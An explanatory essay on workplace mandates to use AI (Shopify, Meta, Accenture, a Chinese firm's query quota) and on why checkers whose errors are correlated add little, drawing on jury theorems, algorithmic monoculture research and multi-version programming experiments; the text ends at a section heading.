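# Mandatory AI adoption and the loss of independent human checks

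## What are people being required to do with AI, and why does it worry some researchers?

An AI mandate is a rule or pressure from an institution that makes using AI a condition of work, study or service. Some mandates are written policies with penalties. Others work through performance reviews, software defaults and targets, which an employer may use while denying that it requires AI. The recent wave began around 2025 and mostly concerns generative AI, meaning chatbots, coding assistants and similar tools that produce text, code or images on request. Companies have been the most public about their mandates, but some universities, health systems and courts also have them.

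Some researchers worry that AI mandates could let mistakes go unnoticed. A non-user, meaning someone who does a given task without AI even if they use it elsewhere, may notice an error that a colleague using an AI tool would miss. If an institution has no non-users left and everyone's tools tend to go wrong in the same places, the same error can get past everyone.

### What employers ask for

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent staff a memo that became a model for others. He expected all employees to learn to use AI in their jobs. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job*, the memo also added AI to the questionnaires for performance and peer reviews, and required teams to show why AI could not do the work before hiring someone. That June Julia Liuson, who runs Microsoft's developer-tools division, told managers that using AI was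 "no longer optional" and that they should consider it when assessing staff. HR Grapevine's *'No longer optional'*, which relays a Business Insider report, adds that the policy was meant to address Microsoft employees' slow adoption of the company's own AI products.

In 2025 Meta asked employees to start recording their "AI-driven impact". That record became a formal part of reviews in 2026 and now influences promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Meta also tracks AI adoption by team on dashboards and runs a game in which staff earn badges. Google moved more slowly. In August 2025 it was still saying that AI use did not count in reviews, according to Shibu's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More* (2025). By early 2026 managers had told some sales, strategy and other non-technical staff that they should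 work AI into their daily routine, and in some cases that AI use would count in reviews later in the year, according to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*.

In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to a leadership post would require "regular adoption" of AI, and it began tracking some senior employees' weekly log-ins. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) lists exemptions for staff in 12 European countries, for the division that handles US federal contracts and for certain joint ventures. Fortune (2026) reports that the accounting firm KPMG and the doorbell-camera maker Ring also link AI use to pay or advancement.

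Press reports of this kind show what managers announced, but seldom what staff then did. The best record of that comes from a medical-device company in China. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the text and time of every query that staff sent to the company's internal assistant. The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees on 1 March 2025, and by the end of the month only 14.8% of them had tried it. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered everyone in the group to submit at least 200 queries a month. A first failure brought a formal warning, and repeated failure brought a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, three months after the order, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once, which left about two in five who had never used it.

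Many employees who complied did little more than was required. Among nonzero monthly totals, 12% were exactly 200 queries and 95% were no higher than 220. Queries clustered in the last working days before the deadline, and 31% of them either repeated one of the employee's earlier queries or had nothing to do with work. In July head office halved the target. Branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare staff under the old and new targets in the same month. The lower target reduced usage by about 29 queries per person per month, and roughly 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, though that figure is based on only eight branches.

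### The retreats of 2026

Several of the best-known mandates have since softened. Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced in April 2025 that AI use would be part of performance reviews. *'I'm not going to force you'* (Munis, 2026) reports that a year later the company had dropped the measure.

Amazon closed an internal leaderboard called KiroRank, which scored employees on their activity on the company's AI coding platform. Some employees had set AI agents to pointless tasks to climb the ranking, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, and a senior vice president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Accounts differ on whether Amazon ever required employees to use AI. In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, a spokesperson says that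 employees built the ranking as a trial, that Amazon never approved it as a formal tool, and that the company neither requires teams to use AI nor treats usage as a performance metric. However, one employee told the technology news site 404 Media that they had cheated on the leaderboard after managers complained of too little AI use. Both accounts can be true, because pressure from managers may not appear in any policy document.

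At Accenture, the problem was the cost of AI use. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and heavy users use many of them. According to leaked audio in 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, the firm was looking for ways to stop non-technical workers from using tokens on trivial jobs such as turning PDFs into slides. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, went further in August 2026, writing that Accenture had asked employees to stop using AI for simple and routine tasks like emails and presentations. The funding changed in October. An internal announcement quoted in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) said that the firm would centrally fund only $29 per person per month on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that project budgets would have to cover the rest. Some employees had been spending $500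 to $1,000. Accenture rejects the word "cap", and its statement to Forbes, quoted in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), says reports of a "firm limit" are incorrect. Other large companies, including Adobe, Atlassian and Citi, have also been limiting AI use because of cost, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*.

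In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some employers hold compulsory AI training sessions, while others set a number of tokens to use or hours to log. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes at length from the report, "Why mandating AI use in the workplace can backfire". Research by Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University, cited in the report, suggests that a mandate may raise productivity at first, but that employees later feel devalued and look for ways to comply superficially.

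That research also suggests that mandates aren't the only way to get people to use AI. Karunakaran and two colleagues spent nearly two years observing two similar divisions of one law firm, both with the same AI drafting tool. One manager presented it to paralegals as a way to work faster. The other asked them which tasks bored them, trained them and set aside time each week to explore the tool. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* reports that the second manager's paralegals used the tool 58% more, so the gentler introduction left less work done without AI. The study covered only one firm and two managers, and the training may have mattered as much as the way the tool was presented.

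Nearly all of these retreats are meant to save money and reduce waste, not to keep some people judging without AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes one small exception, a recruiting company whose head now forbids AI-written text in internal messages. Tangermann also reports experiments in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time if the employee had. Staff who must show AI use at review time may therefore have a reason to hide it the rest of the year, which would make it harder to know which judgments were made without it.

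### How many people use AI at work

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running survey of US employees, has the broadest figures on AI use at work. In August 2026, 16% used AI daily in their job, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

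So many Americans still work without AI, but the national average is a poor guide to any one task. An accountant who uses a chatbot only for emails counts as an AI user in the survey but checks the books without AI. A software team may have nobody left who reads code unaided, even if many hospital porters and cooks have never used a chatbot.

In software development, non-users can also disappear without anyone mandating AI. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a study in 2025 in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without. The developers believed that AI had made them more productive, but measurements showed that the tools of the time had slowed them down. According to The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* (2026), METR tried to repeat the study in February 2026 but could not, because developers refused to give up AI even for a limited number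 of research tasks.

### Five degrees of compulsion

"Mandatory" covers very different arrangements, and they do very different things to the supply of non-users. From the mildest to the strictest:

1. **The institution requires training.** People must attend a course or session on AI. What they do at their desks afterwards is up to them.
2. **The institution measures use and rewards it.** Meta's reviews, Accenture's log-in counts and the Chinese firm's 200 queries all belong here. A person can still do any particular piece of work unaided, at some cost to pay or prospects.
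3. **The institution builds AI into the default workflow.** The summary, draft or score is on the screen when the person opens the file. Emily Rose McRae, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the Washington Post's reporters in 2025 that workers may come to use AI without realising it, as software makers fold it into tools that offices already have.
4. **The institution requires people to consult AI and to justify any departure from it.** Duolingo's chief engineering officer came near this in 2025 by advising engineers to try AI first for every task, and Shopify's hiring rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a human. China's rule that judges consult AI is a more formal relative.
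5. **The institution removes the route without AI.** Nobody does the task by hand any more, or the staff who could have done so have left.

Only removing the option to work without AI eliminates non-users entirely. A duty to consult AI also eliminates them on the tasks it covers, except for people with exemptions. A few US workers have obtained exemptions on religious grounds, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *As bosses push workers to use AI*. But if people must write down a judgment before the AI's answer appears, that first judgment is as independent as a non-user's. If the answer appears first, they can hardly disregard it.

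Defaults may leave almost no non-users, even where the policy says that AI is optional, because someone has to notice the feature and switch it off to avoid using it. Training requirements and quotas are weaker than they sound. Despite the Chinese firm's quota, many employees had never used the assistant, and an employee who meets a quota with repeated or off-task questions is probably still doing the real work unaided. Most of the mandates that make headlines, with their dashboards and promotion rules, are of this weaker kind.

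Companies that cut staff can sometimes reverse the decision. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, cut its headcount by 38% between 2022 and 2024 and said that its AI assistant handled tasks equivalent to more than 800 full-time roles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article also reports that in 2025 Klarna's chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company planned to recruit people again. Customer service staff are fairly easy to find, but a department that had lost its only experienced auditors would take longer to replace them.

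### The terms of the argument

An *independent check* is a second judgment that a person reaches without seeing or relying on the first, so that it does not fail for the same reasons. Even a careful paralegal provides an independent check on a contract only if they read it without first seeing a colleague's notes.

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that different judges tend to make on the same cases, so a second judge often misses what the first missed. They happened before AI too. For example, two accountants who learned from the same faulty textbook will make mistakes on the same entries. AI could spread correlated errors much more widely through *monoculture*, in which people make most decisions of one kind with the same model or very similar models. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with only one variety.

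*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. *Deskilling* is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with help. The difference matters for any remedy because someone with automation bias may judge well once the suggestion is removed, but switching off the software will not restore a lost skill.

With these terms the worry can be set out as five premises:

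1. Mandates reduce the number of non-users.
2. AI models share errors, so that copies of one model, and to some degree different models, go wrong on the same cases.
3. People who use AI adopt many of those errors.
4. Non-users would have caught some of them.
5. Nothing else catches them as well.

If all five premises hold, mandates let through errors that someone would otherwise have found. The size of the effect depends on how strongly each premise holds, and any of them can be false even if the others are true.

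The first premise fails if people only pretend to comply, or if non-users would have disappeared without a mandate. METR's trouble with recruitment points to the second possibility, at least among programmers. In their case, the danger could be real even if the mandate did little to cause it, and repealing the mandate would bring back few non-users. The premise about shared errors needs to be tested by measurement. Models might make many mistakes, but these could vary so much that a second model, or a second attempt by the same model, usually exposes them. The third premise fails if users read AI output critically and correct it.

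The fourth premise shouldn't be taken for granted. A non-user may make the same mistake as the model, which learned it from people, or may make so many other mistakes that nobody listens when they give a correct warning. Non-users also can't catch errors in work they never see. The last premise has to hold up against many other ways of catching errors, including automatic software tests, audits, a deliberately different model and customer complaints. Some of these will work well in one field and hardly at all in another. People notice when a program crashes, for example, but may never notice that a loan was wrongly refused.

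### The case for mandates

Even if every premise were true, a mandate could still be the right policy, because AI might prevent more errors than the lost human checks would have caught. Employers also have some good reasons for their rules.

Productivity is the reason they give most often. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 65% of employees at organisations with AI said it had improved their productivity and efficiency. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports a figure of 77% among people who use AI for coding or for automating processes. These are people's opinions of their own output, which METR's first study showed can be wrong. Gong and colleagues give a more tangible example. With the assistant, a salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could build an account profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by manual search.

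That example also explains why an employer might require staff to use a tool instead of just offering it. The tool was available and useful, but about 85% of staff ignored it in its first month. People stick to routines, and learning a new system takes time before it brings any benefit. A rule gets them to start, as it did for more than two-fifths of the Chinese firm's staff. The study is evidence only against a high quota, since the company did better when it kept the mandate but halved the quota. Accenture makes a related argument that clients are best served by a firm that has adopted the latest tools itself.

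Another reason to require AI is consistency. When everyone works from the same assistant and internal documents, two customers with the same question are more likely to get the same answer, and a manager who finds a fault can correct it once for everybody. Unaided people get tired, skip steps and disagree with one another and with themselves, and a tool that reminds them of skipped steps will prevent some harm. Critics worry about this uniformity because an undetected fault also affects everyone who uses the assistant.

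Lastly, running two systems costs money. An employer that keeps a route without AI must maintain the older software and records, train new staff in both methods, and pay for the slower one. Someone also has to reconcile the results when the two disagree. The employer sees this expense in the accounts every month, but sees the benefit only when a non-user catches something the rest of the staff missed.

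## Why does it matter whether those who check make independent errors?

A second judge adds little when their errors are correlated with the first judge's, even if both are very accurate. Fairly simple mathematics, which began with a question about juries, shows how much of the second judge's benefit is lost.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how a jury's size affects its chance of reaching the right verdict. The jurors choose between two answers by majority vote. Each has the same chance of being right, which is more than half, and they err independently, so learning that one juror is wrong tells you nothing about the others. Under these conditions, the jury's chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three jurors, 90% with nine, and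 98% with 25.

Votes can be dependent even when the voters don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the common assumption that such votes are independent a tempting mistake. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, share a language and a set of concepts, and sit in the same hot or noisy room. If one of them gets the verdict wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, which makes it more likely that the others got it wrong too.

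Even a few misleading cases limit how accurate a jury can be. Suppose each juror is right 75% of the time in nine cases out of ten, but only 25% of the time in the tenth, where a convincing witness is lying. The average juror is still right 70% of the time. If jurors' errors were independent across all cases, nine jurors would reach the right verdict 90% of the time and 25 jurors 98% of the time. With the misleading cases, those figures fall to 86% and just under 90%. No jury can do better than 90%, because a very large one is almost certain to believe the liar.

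Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition in Condorcet's theorem "notoriously violated" and replace the theorem with a more modest one. Under its more defensible assumptions, large groups still make mistakes but do better than small ones. An AI model that every juror consults would be another shared cause of their votes, and probably a strong one.

### How many judges a panel is worth

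We can measure how far two judges err together by scoring each judge 1 for every case they get wrong and 0 for every case they get right. The correlation between their scores, r, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. In the jury with the lying witness, r is only about 0.11, but that is enough to limit accuracy to 90%, however large the jury.

Averaging the opinions of several judges cancels out some of their errors. With n independent judges, the variance of the average, a measure of how much it scatters, is 1/n of a single judge's. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single judge's. The number of independent judges who would give the same result is therefore:

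**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

The formula comes from survey research, where a pollster learns less from ten people in one household than from ten people in ten households. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) applied it to AI models that grade answers and found that nine of them gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

For ten judges with r = 0.2, the formula gives an effective number of 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6. With r = 0.77, it gives 10 / 7.93, or about 1.3. Adding judges soon stops helping because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 for r = 0.2 and about 1.3 for r = 0.77. An institution that has ten judges with r = 0.77 would gain almost nothing by hiring another ninety.

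The effective number measures how much the judges duplicate one another, not how good they are. Ten excellent judges who nearly always agree may be right more often than ten poor ones who err independently. The number also depends on what counts as an error. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026)Scored each answer from a panel of 32 AI judges as right or wrong and found an effective number between 2.0 and 2.2. When they instead measured how closely the panel's spread of answers matched that of a large group of people, the effective number was between 2.3 and 3.8.

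### Two readers and a thousand cases

Many safety checks use just two judges, and the case gets through only if both miss it. Suppose a human reader misses 10% of the cases that need attention, and an AI tool misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of cases, or 5 in 1,000. If their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is:

**ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))**

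Here a and b are the two miss rates. With r = 0.5, the formula gives 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.065, or about 38 in 1,000. The AI misses 50 cases in 1,000 whatever the human does, so the human's contribution is how many of those 50 they catch.

| Correlation of errors | Both miss, per 1,000 | AI's misses that the human catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 12 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 0 |

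The human reader is equally accurate in every row. Someone who tested the human and the AI separately would find miss rates of 10% and 5% each time, and could not tell whether the pair lets through 5 cases or 50. To find out, they would have to compare both readers' answers to the same cases.

A much less accurate reader can still be more useful if their errors are independent of the AI's. Someone who misses 70% of cases, but independently of the AI, would leave 35 in 1,000 cases undetected, slightly fewer than the careful reader whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's. The calculation isn't a reason to hire readers who miss 70% of cases, because it ignores false alarms, and a reader who raises too many wastes everyone's time and soon loses their colleagues' attention. But an employer who picks checkers only for their individual accuracy may pick the wrong ones.

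Errors can become correlated in two ways. The same cases, such as a faint shadow on a mammogram, may be hard for both the person and the model. Or the person may see the model's answer and accept it. If the person judges before seeing the answer, only the second source of correlation disappears.

### Fewer errors, but everywhere at once

A shared model can reduce the average number of errors and still make the remaining ones more dangerous. Suppose 20 banks each have their own clerk to check documents for forgeries, and each clerk fails to recognise 10% of the types of forgery in circulation, independently of the others. A new type of forgery will fool two of the banks on average. The chance that it fools all 20 is one in a hundred billion billion.

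Now all the banks replace their clerks with the same AI model, which fails to recognise only 5% of types. A new forgery fools one bank on average instead of two, so the error rate has halved. But because every bank uses the same model, one type in 20 now fools all 20 banks, and the rest fool none. Before the change, some clerk would almost certainly have spotted any given type.

The new arrangement is better if each bank bears its own losses, since those fall by half. It may be worse if the banks warn one another, because with separate clerks the 18 banks that recognise a forgery can alert the two that don't, whereas no bank can warn the others about a forgery the shared model misses. The harm may also grow faster than the number of banks affected, for example if the banks could cover losses at one of them but not at all 20.

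Shared training data can produce the same effect even if each institution has its own model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that every model in a set gets the same case wrong. In one of its examples, a small group of qualified people is missing from the data by chance. Every lender's model could reject all of them and still be highly accurate overall. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 records has about a 37% chance of including none of them, and it takes about 4,600 records to reduce that chance to 1%.

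Retraining the models on the same records won't help here, because the records contain nothing about the missing group. Other errors arise from random choices during training, so a second run may well avoid them. For some learning methods, Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of every run failing on such a case falls exponentially with the number of runs. Institutions that share a dataset could regain some independence fairly cheaply by training separate models, but would still need more data to find the people it leaves out.

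### Why firms might all adopt the same algorithm and lose by it

The forgery example doesn't explain why institutions would give up their separate judges if doing so made them collectively worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) offers one explanation, using a simple model of hiring.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows how much. A firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates, in which case its mistakes are independent of the other firm's. Or it can use an algorithm, which is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available. The argument then goes as follows:

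1. **If the rival uses a human, the algorithm is the better choice.** The firm gets a more accurate ranking and its mistakes are still independent of its rival's.
2. **If the rival uses the algorithm, copying it has a cost.** When the rival hires first, the other firm has to take the next name on the same list. With its own evaluator, it would often get a fresh first choice instead. If the human and the algorithm were equally accurate, the fresh first choice would be worth more on average, at least under several standard ways of modelling errors in rankings.
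3. **A sufficiently accurate algorithm outweighs that cost.** Beyond a certain level of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it.
4. **Just beyond that level, both firms would have been better off with humans.** Each firm is now only slightly better off than if it alone had kept its human. It would have done better still if both had kept theirs, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

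A small example makes this concrete. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 points. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard formula that makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order, the average value of a firm's hire is:

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
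|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm than with a human, whichever the other firm uses, so both adopt it and get 61.8 each. If both had kept their humans, they would have got 62.1 each. The combined result is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other keeps its human, but the firm with the human would do better by switching. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver has good reason to use it.

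The losses are usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, two firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires. In another, with three firms, each gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. If the algorithm is much more accurate than people, everyone gains by adopting it. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore prove that a more accurate shared tool can make decisions worse overall, but they don't show that it usually does.

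### What changes when adoption is compulsory

The firms in this model choose whether to adopt the algorithm. If it is accurate enough that both would adopt it anyway, ordering them to do so changes nothing, and neither does lifting the order. To bring humans back, someone would have to require or pay a firm to use them.

A mandate does matter when the algorithm is only slightly better than people. Kleinberg and Raghavan find that the firms may then settle on one using the algorithm and the other keeping its human because it does better that way. This would happen in the example above if the algorithm ranked the best candidate first 59% of the time instead of 60%. The two hires would be worth about 125 points together, and a rule that made both firms use the algorithm would reduce that to 123 by removing the human.

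Letting firms choose their own source of advice also limits how much value can be lost. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the hiring model to any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) It shows that the best possible set of choices is never worth more than twice as much as any set in which no firm would gain by changing its own choice alone. This worst-case limit assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

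Their proof looks at the candidates the firms would hire under the best set of choices. If other firms have already taken at least half of that group's value, that value still counts towards the total. Otherwise, more than half is still available when each firm's turn comes, and a firm could get its share by switching to the source of advice it would use under the best set of choices. Since no firm wants to switch, each must already be doing at least that well.

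The second part of the proof fails under a mandate because a firm can't switch, however much it would gain. If an institution ordered everyone to use a ranking barely better than chance, the theorem would put no limit on the loss. Few institutions would knowingly choose such a tool, so the greater danger is one that was good when the mandate began but has since become worse for some kinds of case, while the people who would have abandoned it must keep using it.

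### A defence of monoculture

In a later paper, Raghavan is much less worried about monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines the main objections and concludes that most of them fail, at least in hiring.

The best-known objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it ranks low may be rejected everywhere, while with many different algorithms they would probably be hired somewhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers rank people. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten will be out of work under either system. Even with a shared algorithm, rejection by one employer doesn't imply rejection by the next, because higher-ranked candidates will have taken other jobs by then.

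Monoculture could still be unfair if it always shut out the same sort of person. A bias against a group seems less likely to appear in all of 90 algorithms than in a single one. But with separate algorithms, a candidate whom every employer ranks second can still end up without a job, losing each time to a different rival. If all rankings are equally likely, and two firms choose from three candidates, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Which system is worse for a group depends on the biases of the particular algorithms, and a bias is easier to find when there is only one algorithm to examine.

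Variety also does not guarantee that unemployment falls on different people over time. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so A and C get jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still out of work. Hedden and Raghavan also find no clear answer on whether monoculture gives people too little control over their prospects or makes the system too easy to game.

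Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. Many separate judges collectively know more than one judge does. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates of each candidate's value made better hires than firms that all used a single estimate of the same quality. Separate judges also try more options. If a good candidate has some bad luck early on, a shared system may stop recommending them to anyone, and then it gets no new data to correct its mistake. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated this, separate systems were better at discovering which options were best. Real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately showing some results that they rate lower, and users also reduce it when they don't follow the recommendations.

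However, the information objection applies to a single ordinary algorithm, and an employer could instead use an ensemble, a model that combines the judgments of many. In the hiring simulation, the ensemble did best, the separate judges were close behind, and the single ordinary algorithm was further back. This makes sense because a firm with its own judge uses only that judge's information, while the ensemble uses all the judges' information for every decision. So a monoculture can be at least as accurate as a variety of judges if it uses all their information.

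Hedden and Raghavan doubt that building an ensemble would always be practical. With hiring managers, for example, someone would have to keep asking all of them for their opinions, which is the work the algorithm was meant to avoid. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the managers share. If the errors of ten managers have a correlation of 0.2, averaging their opinions provides only about as much information as 3.6 independent managers would.

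### Does an argument about hiring apply to catching errors?

The reply about exclusion works only if the number of places is fixed, so that when one candidate fails to get a job, another gets it. But if one hospital overlooks a tumour, nothing ensures that another will find it, and if every hospital uses the same model, they can all overlook it. People can then catch fewer errors in total.

Hedden and Raghavan recognise that some decisions lack this constraint. Their example is film awards, where every jury could give its prize to the same actor, and they accept that monoculture would exclude more people there. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Error-checking looks much more like film awards than like hiring, so their best argument does not resolve the worry about non-users.

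Their points about market forces are also weaker here. An employer who finds a good candidate that everyone else has overlooked gets a good employee at little extra cost, so employers have a reason to look where others don't. A hospital gains much less from finding out what other hospitals miss. There are exceptions, such as investors who bet against companies with faulty accounts, but no one profits from discovering most errors.

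Other parts of the hiring literature are less alarming when applied to checking. The loss in the 2021 model comes from two firms competing for the same people. Two radiologists don't compete for tumours, so neither is harmed when the other becomes more accurate. The paradox therefore gives no reason to expect that better tools will make checking worse. The reason for concern is the simpler one shown in the table of joint misses, and it applies only if two judges would otherwise have looked at the same case. If each hospital sees its own patients and no one else reviews their cases, replacing every hospital's judge with a more accurate shared model doesn't remove a second check.

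The idea of an ensemble applies well here. A model that combines many doctors' judgments could miss fewer tumours than any one of them, and an institution might reasonably require its use. But once every doctor relies on the model, they stop forming separate opinions like those it combined, and nobody is left to disagree when it is wrong. The argument about exploration also applies. If a shared tool never flags a certain kind of case, nobody investigates those cases or collects the evidence that would show the tool is wrong.

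### When agreement is weak evidence

People often treat agreement as a sign of truth, but it is weaker evidence when the people who agree relied on the same AI model. Suppose a manager asks five advisers a yes-or-no question to which either answer seems equally likely. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and all five say yes. If they reached their answers independently, the chance that they are right is about 99%. If all five passed on the answer of one AI model that is also right 70% of the time, the chance is 70%. If three used the model and two worked alone, the manager has three independent answers, one from the model and two from the advisers, and the chance is about 93%.

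Mistaken agreement can also spread. In an information cascade, people face the same decision one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose. Once enough people have made the same choice, it is rational for the next person to follow them even if their own evidence points the other way. Each later choice looks like further support but adds no information.

Economists can add AI to this picture by assuming that some people share one model's advice while the rest have only their own evidence. A run of identical choices may then come from many separate judgments or from one forecast that many people repeated. Someone who knows this should discount the agreement and give more weight to their own evidence, which makes them less likely to join a mistaken crowd than in an ordinary cascade.

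The effect of wider AI use depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is less accurate than people's own evidence, wider use makes it more likely that everyone settles on the wrong answer. If it is accurate enough, the group eventually adopts its answer and is wrong exactly as often as the AI is. Between those extremes, a small improvement in the AI can make the group's final answer worse.

People can discount agreement correctly only if they know who used AI. A mandate can help, because an observer can assume that everyone did. Discounting is harder where staff hide their AI use to keep their managers' trust. It also only prevents overconfidence. A manager who realises that five reports came from one model will be less certain, but still has only one opinion.

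### People make the same mistakes too

None of this would be an argument against AI if people's errors were just as correlated. Hedden and Raghavan point out, for example, that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A candidate may therefore face the same prejudice at every firm even if none of them uses an algorithm.

The classic test of whether people make independent errors comes from software. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately. The programs would run side by side, and the system would use the majority's answer. If the teams' mistakes were independent, two programs would hardly ever fail at once. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 students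 at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million further cases. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 joint failures, roughly a tenth as many.

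About half the faults the researchers found affected more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Drawing students from two universities didn't help, since in the researchers' preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. Another is that ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves the misunderstandings that many people share.

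The figure of ten may not hold elsewhere, because the programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and they all worked on one problem. Supporters of the method also criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson concluded that separate programs are less reliable together than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI agents in place of students, and finds that a group of their programs is still more reliable on average than a single one.

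Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when a system must almost never fail, testing can't show that separately written programs fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to count. The same difficulty applies to people and AI models, so a low correlation between their errors on everyday cases is only weak evidence of independence in the rare cases that matter most.

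Whether a mandate makes checking worse therefore depends on how correlated the errors were between the checkers it replaces and those who remain. Two human readers who each miss 10% of cases will both miss 10 in 1,000 if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they will both miss 37, about the same as the human and the AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Replacing one of those two readers with the AI would make almost no difference. But if the human readers' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, they would both miss 19, and the same replacement would double the number of cases missed by both checkers.

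Kohli gives a rough idea of which is more realistic. On simple questions about whether one sentence follows from another, ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies an average correlation between their errors of 0.08 to 0.16. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and takes their majority view as the right answer, so it can't be applied directly to radiologists or auditors. But it suggests that people can err together much less often than two readers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3.

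## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

AI models from rival companies share many of their mistakes, but it is hard to say how many. Even independent models would sometimes fail on the same question, so researchers compare the actual overlap with the amount expected by chance. They disagree about how to calculate that amount.

### Matching wrong answers

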